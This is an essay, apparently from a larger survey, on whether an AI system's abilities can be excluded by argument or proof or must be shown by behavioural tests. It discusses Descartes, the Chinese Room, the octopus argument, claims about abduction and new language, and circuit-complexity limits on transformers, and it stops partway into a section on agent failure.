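# Whether an AI system's capabilities can be excluded in advance or must be established from behavioural evidence

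## Two ways of saying that a machine cannot do something

People who say that an artificial intelligence (AI) system cannot do something usually rely on one of two grounds. Some argue from the system's design, its training, or the mathematics of how it works, and exclude the ability in advance without a test. Others hold that only behaviour can settle the matter, so somebody has to set the system a task and watch what happens. The disagreement is older than computers. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes declared it inconceivable that a machine could give "an appropriately meaningful answer to whatever is said in its presence", as even the dullest person can. He had no talking machine to test, so his claim rested entirely on an argument about what machines are.

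Abramson (2011) points out in *Descartes' influence on Turing* that Descartes accepted that a machine might utter words, and even fitting ones, such as asking what you want when touched in one spot and crying out in pain when touched in another. But Descartes argued that a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action, whereas reason works in every kind of situation. He thought it "morally impossible" for a machine to hold enough parts to cope with everything that comes up in life. Abramson traces this phrase to Descartes's notion of moral certainty, which is how certain people who have never seen Rome are that it is a town in Italy. Such certainty is enough to live by, but it could turn out to be wrong. Abramson adds that Alan Turing had marked a summary of this passage before he proposed the imitation game in 1950, in which a judge questions a person and a machine in writing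 and tries to tell them apart.

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) start from Descartes's sentence and observe that language models appear to challenge it, because they converse fluently on virtually any topic and reliably pass short, controlled versions of Turing's test.

### Language models and benchmarks

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numerical weights that together turn an input into an output, and its developers train it to predict text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which one common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". For each position in a text the model computes how probable every possible next token is, given the tokens so far:

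P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

A good model gives "be" a high probability after "To be or not to". During training, an algorithm compares the model's prediction with the actual next token, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over up to trillions of words. Nearly all current models use a network design called the transformer. Its central step, attention, lets the model's representation of each token include information from other tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", for example, attention can link "it" to "class". To produce text, the model chooses a likely next token, adds it to the input, and repeats the process.

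A system trained only to predict text can continue it plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and on human rankings of answers. Many models also learn to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People seldom use the network by itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, which other researchers call a scaffold. This is the code that composes the model's instructions, calls tools such as a web browser, keeps track of progress and runs the model again until the task is done. A network that fails at a long calculation on its own may manage it with a scaffold that lets it run a program, so a claim about what "the system" can do has to specify whether it means the network alone or the network with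 its scaffold.

Researchers track AI capabilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The tasks are typically standardised questions that each have one correct answer. A benchmark stops being a useful measure of progress once models score close to full marks. Keller and Eisenmann give the examples of SQuAD, a test of question answering, and GLUE, a test of language understanding. BERT, an early transformer model from 2018, came close to full marks on both much sooner than expected. Researchers wrote harder tests, and newer models soon scored close to full marks on those too.

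Millière and Buckner sort the evidence about such systems into two kinds, which fit the old disagreement well. The first concerns the untrained model's architecture, training objective and data. The second concerns how the trained model behaves and what happens inside it when it does. They grant that the first kind can settle some questions, because mathematicians can prove limits on what a transformer computes under given constraints. But before a model is trained, nobody can reliably predict every ability it will acquire. They also warn against the "redescription fallacy", which is to infer that because developers trained a model to predict tokens, all it does is predict tokens, and so it cannot reason. The training objective shaped the system but doesn't fully describe what the system ended up doing.

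### Axiomatic rejection and the duck test

The cognitive scientist Sean Trott calls the two attitudes "axiomatic rejection" and "the duck test" in *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?* He was writing about understanding, but the names suit the wider dispute. Axiomatic rejection means denying from the start that a language model can have some ability, because the model lacks something the ability requires, such as a body or contact with the things words refer to. The duck test judges a model by its behaviour, on the principle that something that looks, swims and quacks like a duck is probably a duck.

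Both attitudes have awkward implications, as *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott et al., 2022) shows with an experiment on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The experiment used the false-belief task, which psychologists devised for children. An object moves, a character may or may not know about the move, and the right answer depends on where the character believes the object is. GPT-3 got about 74.5% of the items right, compared with 82.7% for human participants.

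If a language model passes a false-belief task, someone who holds that such models cannot reason about beliefs has to say that the task is faulty, perhaps because the model exploited a cue in the wording that the experimenters missed. They have to say the same about every other test a model passes, so no behaviour could settle the dispute. Psychologists have also relied on false-belief tasks for conclusions about infants and apes, and if the tasks are faulty, those conclusions are in doubt too.

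The duck tester, by contrast, has to accept that GPT-3 could reason about beliefs, though less well than people do. If exposure to text is enough to produce this ability, the case that children need an inborn faculty or social experience to develop it becomes weaker. Trott also asks how many tasks a model must pass and whether the pass mark is the average human score. He suspects that many answers will look arbitrary.

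An intermediate view, which the study associates with the psychologist Tomer Ullman, is that a test may be valid for people but not for language models, because the two could reach the same answers in different ways. On this view, the research on infants can still be valid. But anyone who holds it must explain how the two processes differ, which requires experiments, including some on the model's internal workings. The study endorses none of the three views. In his own essay, Trott concludes that he is "more of a duck tester at heart" because he thinks scientific claims should be testable.

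### Three senses of "cannot"

Part of the disagreement comes from the ambiguity of "cannot". "It cannot do this" may mean that no system of this kind ever could, whatever its size or training. Descartes meant this about machines in general. The computer scientist Yann LeCun makes a similarly broad claim about language models that generate text token by token. He says they lack, in principle, a world model, which is an internal picture of their surroundings on which to try out actions before taking them. Van Duijn and colleagues call the point contested. "It cannot do this" may also mean that one particular model cannot do the task however anyone uses it. Very often, though, the speaker's evidence shows only that the model did not do the task in a particular test.

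The false-belief experiment shows the difference between these two claims. Trott and his colleagues also ran smaller versions of GPT-3, and the smallest, with an estimated 350 million weights against 175 billion for the largest, did no better than chance. That result covers only one test, and showing that the small model cannot do the task at all would require testing it under other conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists the conditions an evaluator should specify, which are the exact version of the model, any further training, the settings, the tools available to it, and how much text or how many attempts it may use. A capability is what a system would reliably do under suitable conditions, so failure under one set of conditions does not rule out success under others. Nor does the small model's failure support the claim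 that no language model could do the task, because larger versions in the same experiment did far better than chance.

Researchers do make this leap in print, however, and Bowman (2021) gives an example in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang added distracting sentences to the passages on which SQuAD's questions are based. The sentences were meant to mislead models but not human readers, and the best model's score fell from 81 to 39. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on the same altered passages, yet papers still cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems". Bowman also took a random sample of ten conference papers from 2021 that analysed the weaknesses of language models, and none examined a model released after the summer of 2019. This lag matters because models with nearly the same design can perform very differently. On a test of commonsense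 reasoning that requires working out what a pronoun refers to, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a close successor, scored 96%.

### What an exclusion forbids

Some claims that a machine cannot do something rule out a behaviour, while others rule out only a way of describing it. This distinction cuts across the three senses of "cannot" and probably causes more confusion than they do.

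As Abramson reads him, Descartes ruled out a behaviour, namely giving sensible answers to whatever people say, so a single machine that did this would refute him. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the other kind of claim in 2020. They argued that a system trained only on the form of language (strings of text) has no way to learn meaning. Bowman finds the argument convincing on definitions of meaning that relate language to a reality outside it, but he points out that it doesn't, on its own, predict how a model will perform on tasks that consist entirely of text. Suppose that a translation program builds a rich internal model of the world purely from reading, and consults that model whenever it interprets a sentence. On such a definition the program still works without meaning, so it could translate perfectly without refuting Bender and Koller's argument.

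An argument like that may well be sound, but it can't be used to predict what the system will fail to do. Bowman found papers that mistakenly cited Bender and Koller as if they had measured how models perform. One paper used their argument to motivate a new training technique, but the technique still trained the model on text alone and so could not have met the objection.

"It does not understand" implies "it cannot do this task" only if the task requires understanding, in the same sense of the word. With that premise, the claim rules out the model performing the task. If the model then performs it, either the model understands after all or the task never required understanding. Axiomatic rejection always means giving up the premise about the task, which is why every test that a model passes has to be discarded. This is logically legitimate, but it means that the original claim is no longer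 about what the model can do.

Whether a claim that a machine cannot do something is testable can depend less on its wording than on how its holder would respond to a counterexample. Scholars disagree about how Descartes would have responded. Abramson reports that, on John Cottingham's interpretation, Descartes would have given up the test if a talking machine turned up, while Keith Gunderson thought that Descartes would sooner have supposed that God had granted the machine's inventor an extra soul to go with it. On Gunderson's account, no machine could have made Descartes give up his claim about conversation. It therefore seems reasonable for Trott to ask people who reject abilities on principle to state exactly what would satisfy their criterion before a model seems to meet it.

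### What hangs on the answer

Mistakes in either direction cause harm. A developer who wrongly concludes that a model cannot help someone make a weapon has no reason to build a safeguard, so the ability stays unguarded until a user finds it. If the developer wrongly concludes that a model can do something, people will trust it with work that it does badly, and effort will go into guarding against abilities it does not have. Bowman warns that hype can encourage reckless use in settings where errors do great harm, but he worries more about claims that understate what systems can do. Such claims leave society unprepared for systems that work well, and they damage the credibility of the people who make them. A company that can see its system working has little reason to listen to critics who insist that it understands nothing, and may then ignore the same critics when they warn, correctly, that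 the system is biased.

Carro and colleagues note that several of the main provisions of the European Union's AI Act refer to benchmarks, so test results now affect what the law requires of developers. For a decision about safety, the useful claim is that a particular model cannot cause the harm in question however anyone uses it, because some users will try methods that no evaluator thought of. A report that the model failed one test is too weak to establish this. An argument that the model lacks understanding may be irrelevant, since a program with no grasp of meaning, in Bender and Koller's sense, could still write working code for breaking into a computer network.

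## The argument that a necessary ingredient is missing

Many arguments that exclude an ability in advance have the same form: doing X requires Y, systems of this kind lack Y, so they cannot do X. The form is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. They might argue that Y is only how humans do X and there are other ways to do it, or that nobody has shown Y is absent, only inferred it from how developers trained the system. It also matters whether X is a behaviour, which a test could reveal, or something like understanding.

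### Meaning

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) criticised claims about programs, developed by Roger Schank's group at Yale, that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The program could answer, as a person would, that the man did not eat the hamburger, although the story does not include this detail. Supporters of what Searle called "strong AI" concluded that such a program literally understood the story.

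Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and rules in English for matching Chinese symbols by shape. He follows the rules and hands back symbols in response to those he receives. Unknown to him, the people outside regard the symbols they send in as stories and questions, and the symbols he returns as answers. Searle stipulates that these answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese.

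Searle's premises are that a program consists entirely of operations on symbols identified by shape, and that a person could carry out any such operations without understanding anything. It follows that running a program is never enough for understanding. Searle accepts that machines can think, because he counts brains as machines. He holds that brains produce understanding through their physical and chemical powers, but leaves open whether other materials could do the same.

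The Chinese Room argument does not rule out any behaviour, because it assumes that the man in the room gives perfect answers. To use it to show that a system lacks some ability, someone would have to add the premise that answering questions about stories requires understanding. The man is a counterexample to that premise, since he answers such questions without understanding them.

Critics dispute whether Searle has shown that understanding is absent. According to the "systems reply", the man is only one part of a larger system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that if the man memorised the rules and worked outdoors, the whole system would be inside him and he would still not understand Chinese. Some opponents then suggest that his head would contain a second system, which does understand. Searle objects that their only evidence for this is that the answers are correct,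 and whether correct answers show understanding is the point in dispute. But Searle also seems to need an argument for moving from the claim that the man doesn't understand Chinese to the claim that nothing in him does. This dispute doesn't affect the question about capabilities, because both sides agree about what answers the room produces.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, asked instead whether a system could learn meaning in the first place (NLU stands for natural language understanding). They define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or sounds. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language:

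M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller treat meaning as a relation M between expressions and communicative intents. M contains each pair (e, i) in which people can use expression e to convey intent i, and understanding means recovering i from e. Learning M requires some evidence about intents. Bender and Koller define a language model as any system trained only to predict strings, so it receives only expressions. They conclude that it cannot learn meaning, however much text it is trained on.

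They illustrate the argument with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns from statistical patterns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus gets by with "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. The octopus has never connected the word "stick" with a stick, so it can't give useful help.

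Bowman is right that the conclusion about meaning does not, on its own, predict performance on text. But Bender and Koller also make predictions about behaviour. They say that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive version of Turing's test, and that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, with no sample inputs or outputs, could not work out what a program would print. They also gave GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the words "Three plus five equals" and collected five continuations. None gave eight, and Bender and Koller argued that the problem was beyond "any pure LM".

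Language models now do such sums easily. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, already reported that models could solve many difficult mathematical problems. This may be partly because ordinary text contains more than form in Bender and Koller's sense. They concede that code on GitHub includes unit tests, short programs that state what output a given input should produce, and that a learner able to recognise these would have "partial grounding". Web pages also contain many worked sums and instructions with reported results, which could provide grounding in much the same way. If so, the premise that the data contain only form, though true of the octopus, is doubtful for real models.

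The premise that learning meaning requires more than form rests partly on research with children. Bender and Koller cite Dutch children who watched German television by choice and did not learn German, and infants who picked up Mandarin sounds from a person in the room but not from recordings. This is good evidence about how humans learn, but it doesn't rule out other learners learning differently. In *Large Language Models*, van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) find it remarkable how much language models have learned without perception or bodily experience.

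Bender and Koller reject the suggestion that the octopus could succeed with enough text, because people keep saying new things and it would have to memorise infinitely many replies. That follows only if memorising is the only alternative to grasping meaning. A learner that extracts general rules can answer questions it has never seen. Bender and Koller also discuss programs that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, with no paired sentences. They write that if these became as accurate as ordinary translation programs, it would seem to contradict their conclusion. They respond as axiomatic rejection always does, by saying that accurate translation might not require understanding.

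Millière and Buckner suggest distinguishing inferential from referential competence, which helps to show where the octopus argument still holds. Inferential competence is skill with relations between words, as in defining, paraphrasing, translating and drawing conclusions. Referential competence is the ability to connect words with things, such as picking out the hammer when somebody asks for it. The octopus argument is persuasive about picking out a coconut, but much weaker about tasks whose input and output are both text, such as giving advice on fighting a bear with sticks. The octopus fails at that task partly because it has overheard only two people's chat, while a language model may have been trained on survival manuals.

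### New hypotheses

In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy (2026) argues that AI lacks the ability to form new explanatory hypotheses, a missing ingredient that sounds more like a skill. Zahavy is a researcher at Google DeepMind who worked on AlphaProof, a system that proves mathematical theorems. He uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between deduction, induction and abduction. Deduction applies a rule to a case to get a result. Induction infers a rule from many cases and their results. Abduction starts from a surprising result and proposes something that would explain it, which may be a new rule. Zahavy holds that AI has mastered induction and is quickly mastering deduction, but lacks a mechanism for abduction.

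Zahavy's evidence is Albert Einstein's route to general relativity between 1907 and 1915. The theory rests on the equivalence principle, which states that gravity and acceleration have the same effects locally. He argues that Einstein could not have reached this principle by induction, because the data gave him almost no reason to look for it. Newton's theory was extremely accurate. Astronomers knew of one anomaly, in the orbit of Mercury, and attributed it to an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Einstein could not have deduced the principle either, because it was one of the theory's premises.

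Einstein imagined someone falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity, and a physicist in an elevator accelerating through deep space, who would see dropped objects fall just as they do on Earth. Zahavy calls this embodied simulation, since it draws on remembered physical sensation. A language model has no such sensations, so he concludes that it is "structurally incapable" of the jump to new axioms.

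Unlike Searle, Zahavy rules out a behaviour. He says a current language model, given only the knowledge available to Einstein, would not invent general relativity. Experiments with models trained on old texts bear on such claims. But Zahavy excludes less than his title suggests. He thinks a model that started from Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the theory. In his view, it could also notice that the constant speed of light in electromagnetic theory conflicts with Newton's absolute time, and might catch the mistake that delayed Einstein and his collaborator Marcel Grossmann by two years.

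*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes a public reply in which a critic named Zheng-Xin pointed out that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations without the elevator thought experiment. Feynman treated gravity as a force carried by a field in flat spacetime, much as physicists treat electromagnetism. The field has to be of a type called massless spin-2. It responds to energy and carries energy itself, so it must also act on itself. Requiring the equations to remain consistent under this self-action leads to Einstein's theory. *A road map for Feynman's adventures in the land of gravitation* (2021) explains that the curvature of spacetime is a by-product in Feynman's version. *Einstein's impact on the physics of the twentieth century* suggests that, without Einstein, physicists would presumably have found general relativity by a similar route, though much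 later.

Zahavy could partly answer this argument. According to *Time and causality in quantum gravity* (2026), the spin-2 derivation yields the dynamics of general relativity but does not fully account for how gravity is connected to the geometry of spacetime. The derivation also uses ideas that nobody had in 1915, since Markus Fierz and Wolfgang Pauli discussed the equation for a free spin-2 field only in 1939. But Zahavy himself classes proposing a field theory of gravity modelled on electromagnetism as deduction, and Feynman's derivation begins with a similar proposal. So deriving Einstein's equations, at least, does not appear to require a body or the memory of one.

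Balani and Panda add a second case, Max Planck's proposal in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation in discrete units, E = hν, where ν is the frequency and h is a constant. Planck reached this by counting the ways to divide energy among oscillators, without imagining any sensation. Balani and Panda then propose a different missing ingredient, arguing that a system will abandon a bad rule only if being wrong uses up more of its physical resources, whereas a transformer's computation uses no more when the answer is wrong. That may be true of transformers, but they have not tested whether this physical penalty is necessary for forming hypotheses, so the ingredient they propose is no better established than the one they reject.

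Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, asks whose body the argument requires. If scientific concepts need only have come from people with bodies, language models already meet the condition, because they learn from what such people wrote. If the reasoner itself must have a body, one counterexample would refute the claim, and Farmer offers one. Given a figure from a theory about the lasting traces of gravitational waves, a model proposed that the theory's central mathematical structure was equivalent to one that astronomers use to map mass from the distorted images of galaxies, and then verified the equivalence. Farmer treats this as evidence that such a thing can happen, without claiming how often it does. A defender of Zahavy could reply that matching two existing structures is a smaller step than inventing an axiom.

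There is little evidence that models lack abduction. Zahavy infers its absence mainly from their lack of sensory grounding. He also cites studies in which transformers struggled to work out the rules of arithmetic, but finding a rule behind examples is induction, which he says models have mastered. Direct tests have had mixed results. Balani and Panda report that, on a benchmark by Sun and Saparov, models formed good hypotheses about simple artificial worlds but did worse as the worlds became more complex. This looks more like a limited ability than a missing one. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) splits the jump into four steps and tests the first two. Several models gave up their usual answer when the stated constraints excluded it and found a correct one instead. The experiment doesn't show whether a model can propose the constraints itself, which is the part closest to what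 Einstein did.

*The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) describes Zahavy's limit as still debated, now that laboratory work has confirmed predictions from hypotheses that the AI system Co-Scientist generated. Those hypotheses were not new axioms of physics, so they do not refute the narrowest version of his claim. Luciano Floridi and colleagues, as summarised by Balani and Panda, say that models have only an "abductive appearance" because the text they learned from is already full of explanations. On that view, a successful hypothesis would not count as abduction, so the claim that models lack abduction would no longer rule out any behaviour.

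### New language

In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, published in September 2026, the sociologist of science Harry Collins argues that the missing ingredient lies outside the individual, because human intelligence belongs to groups. English exists in the society that speaks it, and a person absorbs it by living there. Similarly, the members of a scientific specialism settle together what to look for and what counts as a result, and they invent new language for problems that nobody foresaw. Language models learn the statistics of what people have written on the internet, which nearly lets them pass as members. Collins says that they still fall short at the frontier, where the group is still inventing its language.

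Collins asks only whether a machine can "mimic or reproduce" human intelligence, to avoid discussing what happens inside it, and he would accept an unconscious machine that behaved like a colleague. His answer to whether anyone can build one is "Not yet". His exclusion is therefore about behaviour, and only in open science. He accepts that computers can make discoveries in closed domains, where the entities and rules are fixed, and he counts mathematics and the prediction of how proteins fold among these. His argument is consistent with OpenAI's report, days before his article appeared, that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

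The argument is weakest in its distinction between closed and open domains, because after a machine succeeds in a domain, it is easy to say that the domain must have been closed all along. The exclusion is testable only if someone specifies which problems are open before a machine solves one.

It is also unclear how much membership a contributor needs. Collins, who spent years among gravitational-wave physicists from the mid-1990s, is known for the idea of interactional expertise, which is fluency in a specialism's language without doing its work. If an outsider can gain this fluency through talk alone, a system with no hands and no laboratory might gain much of it too. *Expertise revisited I* (2016) recommends assuming, until someone proves otherwise, that people need to take part in a practice before they can master its language. The argument also depends on what "inventing new language"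 means. A model can coin a word at any time, but the word becomes part of the language only when a community adopts it. If "inventing" includes that adoption, membership is required more or less by definition, and the argument is as much about the standing of machines among scientists as about their abilities.

Collins has better grounds than most for saying that a necessary ingredient is missing. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) draws on a 2014 study in which physicists explained how they chose to ignore a fringe paper on gravitational waves. The paper is available to any model, but the specialists' decision to disregard it may exist only in their conversation. This specific gap in the data would close, at least in part, for a system with access to that conversation.

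### The redescription fallacy

People often support the claim that a necessary ingredient is missing with the redescription fallacy, such as inferring "it cannot reason" from "it only predicts the next word". Millière and Buckner compare this to concluding that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers that strike strings. A brain is likewise a collection of firing neurons, yet brains think. In each case the low-level description is true but does not settle what the parts can do when organised in the right way.

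For a language model, the open question is what good prediction requires. Many texts contain sums, and the most efficient way to predict the number after "equals" in sums the model has never seen is to add. The training objective doesn't specify addition, but it rewards any internal process that adds. Van Dijk and colleagues point to evidence that models develop structure the objective doesn't specify. Researchers who examined the internal activity of models found that the models represent sentences as phrases within phrases, although they were trained only to predict words.

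Millière and Buckner consider an argument from a mechanical description valid if it comes with evidence that a system fitting that description inherently cannot have the capability in question. They think the general features of an untrained model often do not provide that evidence, so many of these disputes depend on experiments with trained models.

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks lack the internal structure needed to recombine familiar elements systematically, as a person does who has learned "jump" and "walk twice" and so understands "jump twice". A 2018 test called SCAN required networks to translate such commands into sequences of actions, including combinations they had not seen in training. Early results were poor, but many transformer-based models later reached good or perfect accuracy, some with modified architectures. In a 2023 experiment by Brenden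 Lake and Marco Baroni, however, a standard transformer learned to generalise systematically after training on a stream of varied artificial tasks. Nobody could therefore have told whether a model had this ability just from knowing that it was a transformer.

Those who exclude a capability in advance can best reply that they are doing more than redescribing the system, for instance as a predictor of strings. Bender and Koller argue that strings leave something undetermined, and no learner can recover from its data a fact that the data leave completely open. In one of their examples, a model learns from English text and, separately, from a large set of photographs with no captions. Someone then shows it a picture and asks how many dogs are jumping. Nothing in its training has linked the word "dog" to any part of any photograph. This is the type of argument Millière and Buckner ask for, because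 it gives a reason why that kind of training could not produce the ability.

The argument's strength depends on how much the data leave open, which is hard to judge by reasoning alone. The translation programs that Bender and Koller discuss learned to translate without paired sentences, presumably because the patterns of one language resemble those of another. The patterns in text and in photographs might also resemble each other enough for a system to learn to match them without paired examples. A gap in the training data therefore seems a good reason to doubt an ability and to test for it, but a reason to exclude the ability only when someone can show that nothing else in the data fills the gap.

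### Images, tools and trial and error

Several of these arguments concern systems that learn from text alone, but many current systems also learn from other sources. Bender and Koller define a language model by its training on string prediction, and they accept that a system which also learns from photographs or interaction could conceivably learn some meaning. A model trained on captioned pictures has the link between the word "dog" and dogs that was missing from their example. A model trained by trial and error on programming tasks, where it writes code, runs it and is rewarded when the output is right, has the inputs and outputs that their Java learner lacked. Millière and Buckner cite an argument that even the human ratings used to turn a text predictor into an assistant tie its outputs to a standard outside language, and so might ground them in the world.

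Searle considered a robot with a television camera and motors, and answered that the camera would only send more symbols into the Chinese room. The man inside would shuffle them by the same rules, unaware that some came from a camera and that others moved a leg. Searle's conclusion that running a program is not enough for understanding applies to every computer program, whatever is attached to it. It can apply this widely because it doesn't rule out any behaviour.

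Zahavy thinks pictures and video are not enough. In his view, a video generator shows an apple falling because unsupported things usually fall in its training data, and it has no model of gravity. He thinks the system needs a simulated world in which it can intervene, for example by cutting the elevator cable to see what happens. He names Genie, which generates environments a user can act in, as a step in that direction. His exclusion would therefore no longer apply to a system that could intervene in this way. Present systems may already meet that condition, since an agent that can write and run a physics simulation can also cut a simulated cable and look at the result, although it would be working within laws that somebody had already written down.

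Collins's condition is social, so cameras and simulators do little to meet it. A system would meet it by taking part in the daily work of a research group, including the conversations that are never published.

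## Exclusion by mathematical proof

Complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory and hardware problems require, can sometimes supply the kind of evidence that Millière and Buckner ask for. Its theorems about transformers start from the fact that the network does a bounded amount of work for each token it produces. The input passes through a fixed number of layers, however hard the question is. If a problem needs more successive steps than the layers provide, the model can't work out the answer in one pass.

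### What one pass can compute

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited precision can solve only problems in the class TC⁰ if it answers immediately after reading its input. Limited precision here means that each number inside the network has at most about log n bits when the input has n tokens.

TC⁰ is a class of problems defined by the circuits that can solve them. A circuit is a network of simple gates that each take in bits and output one bit. TC⁰ circuits may use AND, OR and NOT gates, as well as majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. The number of gates can grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The depth, which is the longest chain of gates from input to output, must stay the same however long the input gets. TC⁰ therefore contains the problems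 that many simple processors working in parallel could solve in a fixed number of rounds.

Kolaitis and Sengupta summarise how such proofs work in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). The mathematician builds a small circuit for each operation inside a layer, then joins the circuits of successive layers. The circuit needs majority gates because attention averages numbers from across the input. Each layer adds a fixed depth and the number of layers is fixed, so the whole circuit has a fixed depth. Merrill and Sabharwal see this limit as the drawback of parallelism. Transformers process all the tokens of a text at once, which makes it practical to train them on a massive scale. Any equally parallel design would probably have similar limits.

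Merrill and Sabharwal list problems that these transformers cannot solve perfectly on long inputs, including solving systems of linear equations, deciding whether a given grammar generates a given sentence, and SAT, which asks whether any assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes it true. But each of these three exclusions depends on an unproved conjecture. For linear equations, the conjecture is that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Most theorists believe this, but Kolaitis and Sengupta still described it as open in August 2026.

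Some exclusions can be proved without relying on an unproven conjecture. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a transformer's precision stays constant as inputs get longer, it can solve only problems in AC⁰, a class whose circuits have no majority gates. Mathematicians proved decades ago that AC⁰ circuits cannot tell whether a long string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Binghui Peng and colleagues, 2024) shows that a single transformer layer cannot compose two functions, for example by looking up a parent's parent to find a person's grandparent, if the family tree is large enough. Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* reports that Peng and others extended the result to several layers in December 2024,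 again without relying on a conjecture.

Failures in practice often have nothing to do with these limits. According to Quanta Magazine, GPT-4 multiplied two four-digit numbers correctly only 4% of the time in early 2023. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem doesn't exclude multiplication, which is in TC⁰. It doesn't exclude addition either. The article describes an experiment in which researchers trained a transformer to add 20-digit numbers and tested it on 100-digit ones. Its accuracy rose from about 3% to 98% when they added information about each digit's position, so the initial failure was due to how the numbers were presented.

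### Writing out the steps

Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem does not apply to a model that reads its own output before it answers, as they acknowledge. A chain of thought works in this way, and a simple puzzle shows why it makes a difference. Five cups, numbered 1 to 5, stand in a row, and the prompt gives a list of swaps:

- Start: 1 2 3 4 5
- Swap the first and second cups: 2 1 3 4 5
- Swap the second and fifth cups: 2 5 3 4 1
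- Swap the first and third cups: 3 5 2 4 1

A model that writes down each new row needs only the latest row and the next swap at each step, so every step is equally easy and the list of swaps can be as long as its working space allows. A model that has to name the first cup immediately must combine all the swaps inside its layers. It could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 10 rounds for 1,024 swaps and 20 rounds for about a million. The number of rounds grows with the list, so any fixed number of layers is eventually too few for this method. A standard conjecture (that TC⁰ is smaller than a class called NC¹) implies that no other method can work in a fixed number of rounds either.

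Li and colleagues trained small transformers on a general version of this puzzle, in which each instruction rearranges all five items. Models that answered at once were right about 20% of the time in most conditions, the rate expected from guessing among five options. Models that wrote out the intermediate arrangements did well, even though the researchers counted a success only when every token of the chain was right.

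The written steps seem to help because the model feeds its results back in. Each written token returns to the bottom layer as input, so the next step can use the full depth of the network again. To test whether the steps helped only by giving the model more information during training, the researchers trained other models to predict the same intermediate arrangements without reading their own predictions. These models did worse, and the gap was especially large for networks with few layers.

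*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the number of intermediate steps changes what a transformer can do. The table combines its results with a later, stricter limit that Kolaitis and Sengupta report for very short chains.

| Intermediate steps for an input of n tokens | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
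| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve in one reading, including the cups |
| About n² | Also whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

The last row means that, with enough written steps, the same basic design can do whatever an ordinary computer can do in polynomial time. The proof shows how to choose weights so that each written token carries out one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The proof relies on some idealised assumptions, including a slight change to how the network rescales its internal numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal note that running a large model for so many steps is probably impractical.

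Such proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Haotian Ye, who worked on an earlier proof about chain of thought, makes this point in Quanta Magazine. *Can LLMs Be Computers* (Tzamos, 2026) demonstrates in practice that such weights exist. Tzamos and his colleagues at the company Percepta built a computer inside a transformer that executes C programs for millions of steps, token by token, without calling an external tool. They built that ability in deliberately, so it doesn't show how reliably an ordinary language model would carry out a long calculation.

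### From one pass to a failing agent

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, use complexity theory to reach a much broader conclusion. They argue that language models and agents built on them cannot carry out tasks beyond a certain complexity, or check whether others have done them correctly. Landymore brought the argument to a wide audience in the Futurism article *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*.

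The argument starts with a count of operations. If a prompt has N tokens and the model represents each as a list of d numbers, one pass takes on the order of N² · d operations, because attention compares every token with every other. The count doesn't depend on the prompt's content. The Sikkas found that the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct always used 109,243,372,873 operations on a 17-token prompt, whether the prompt was a question about renewable energy or an algebra puzzle.

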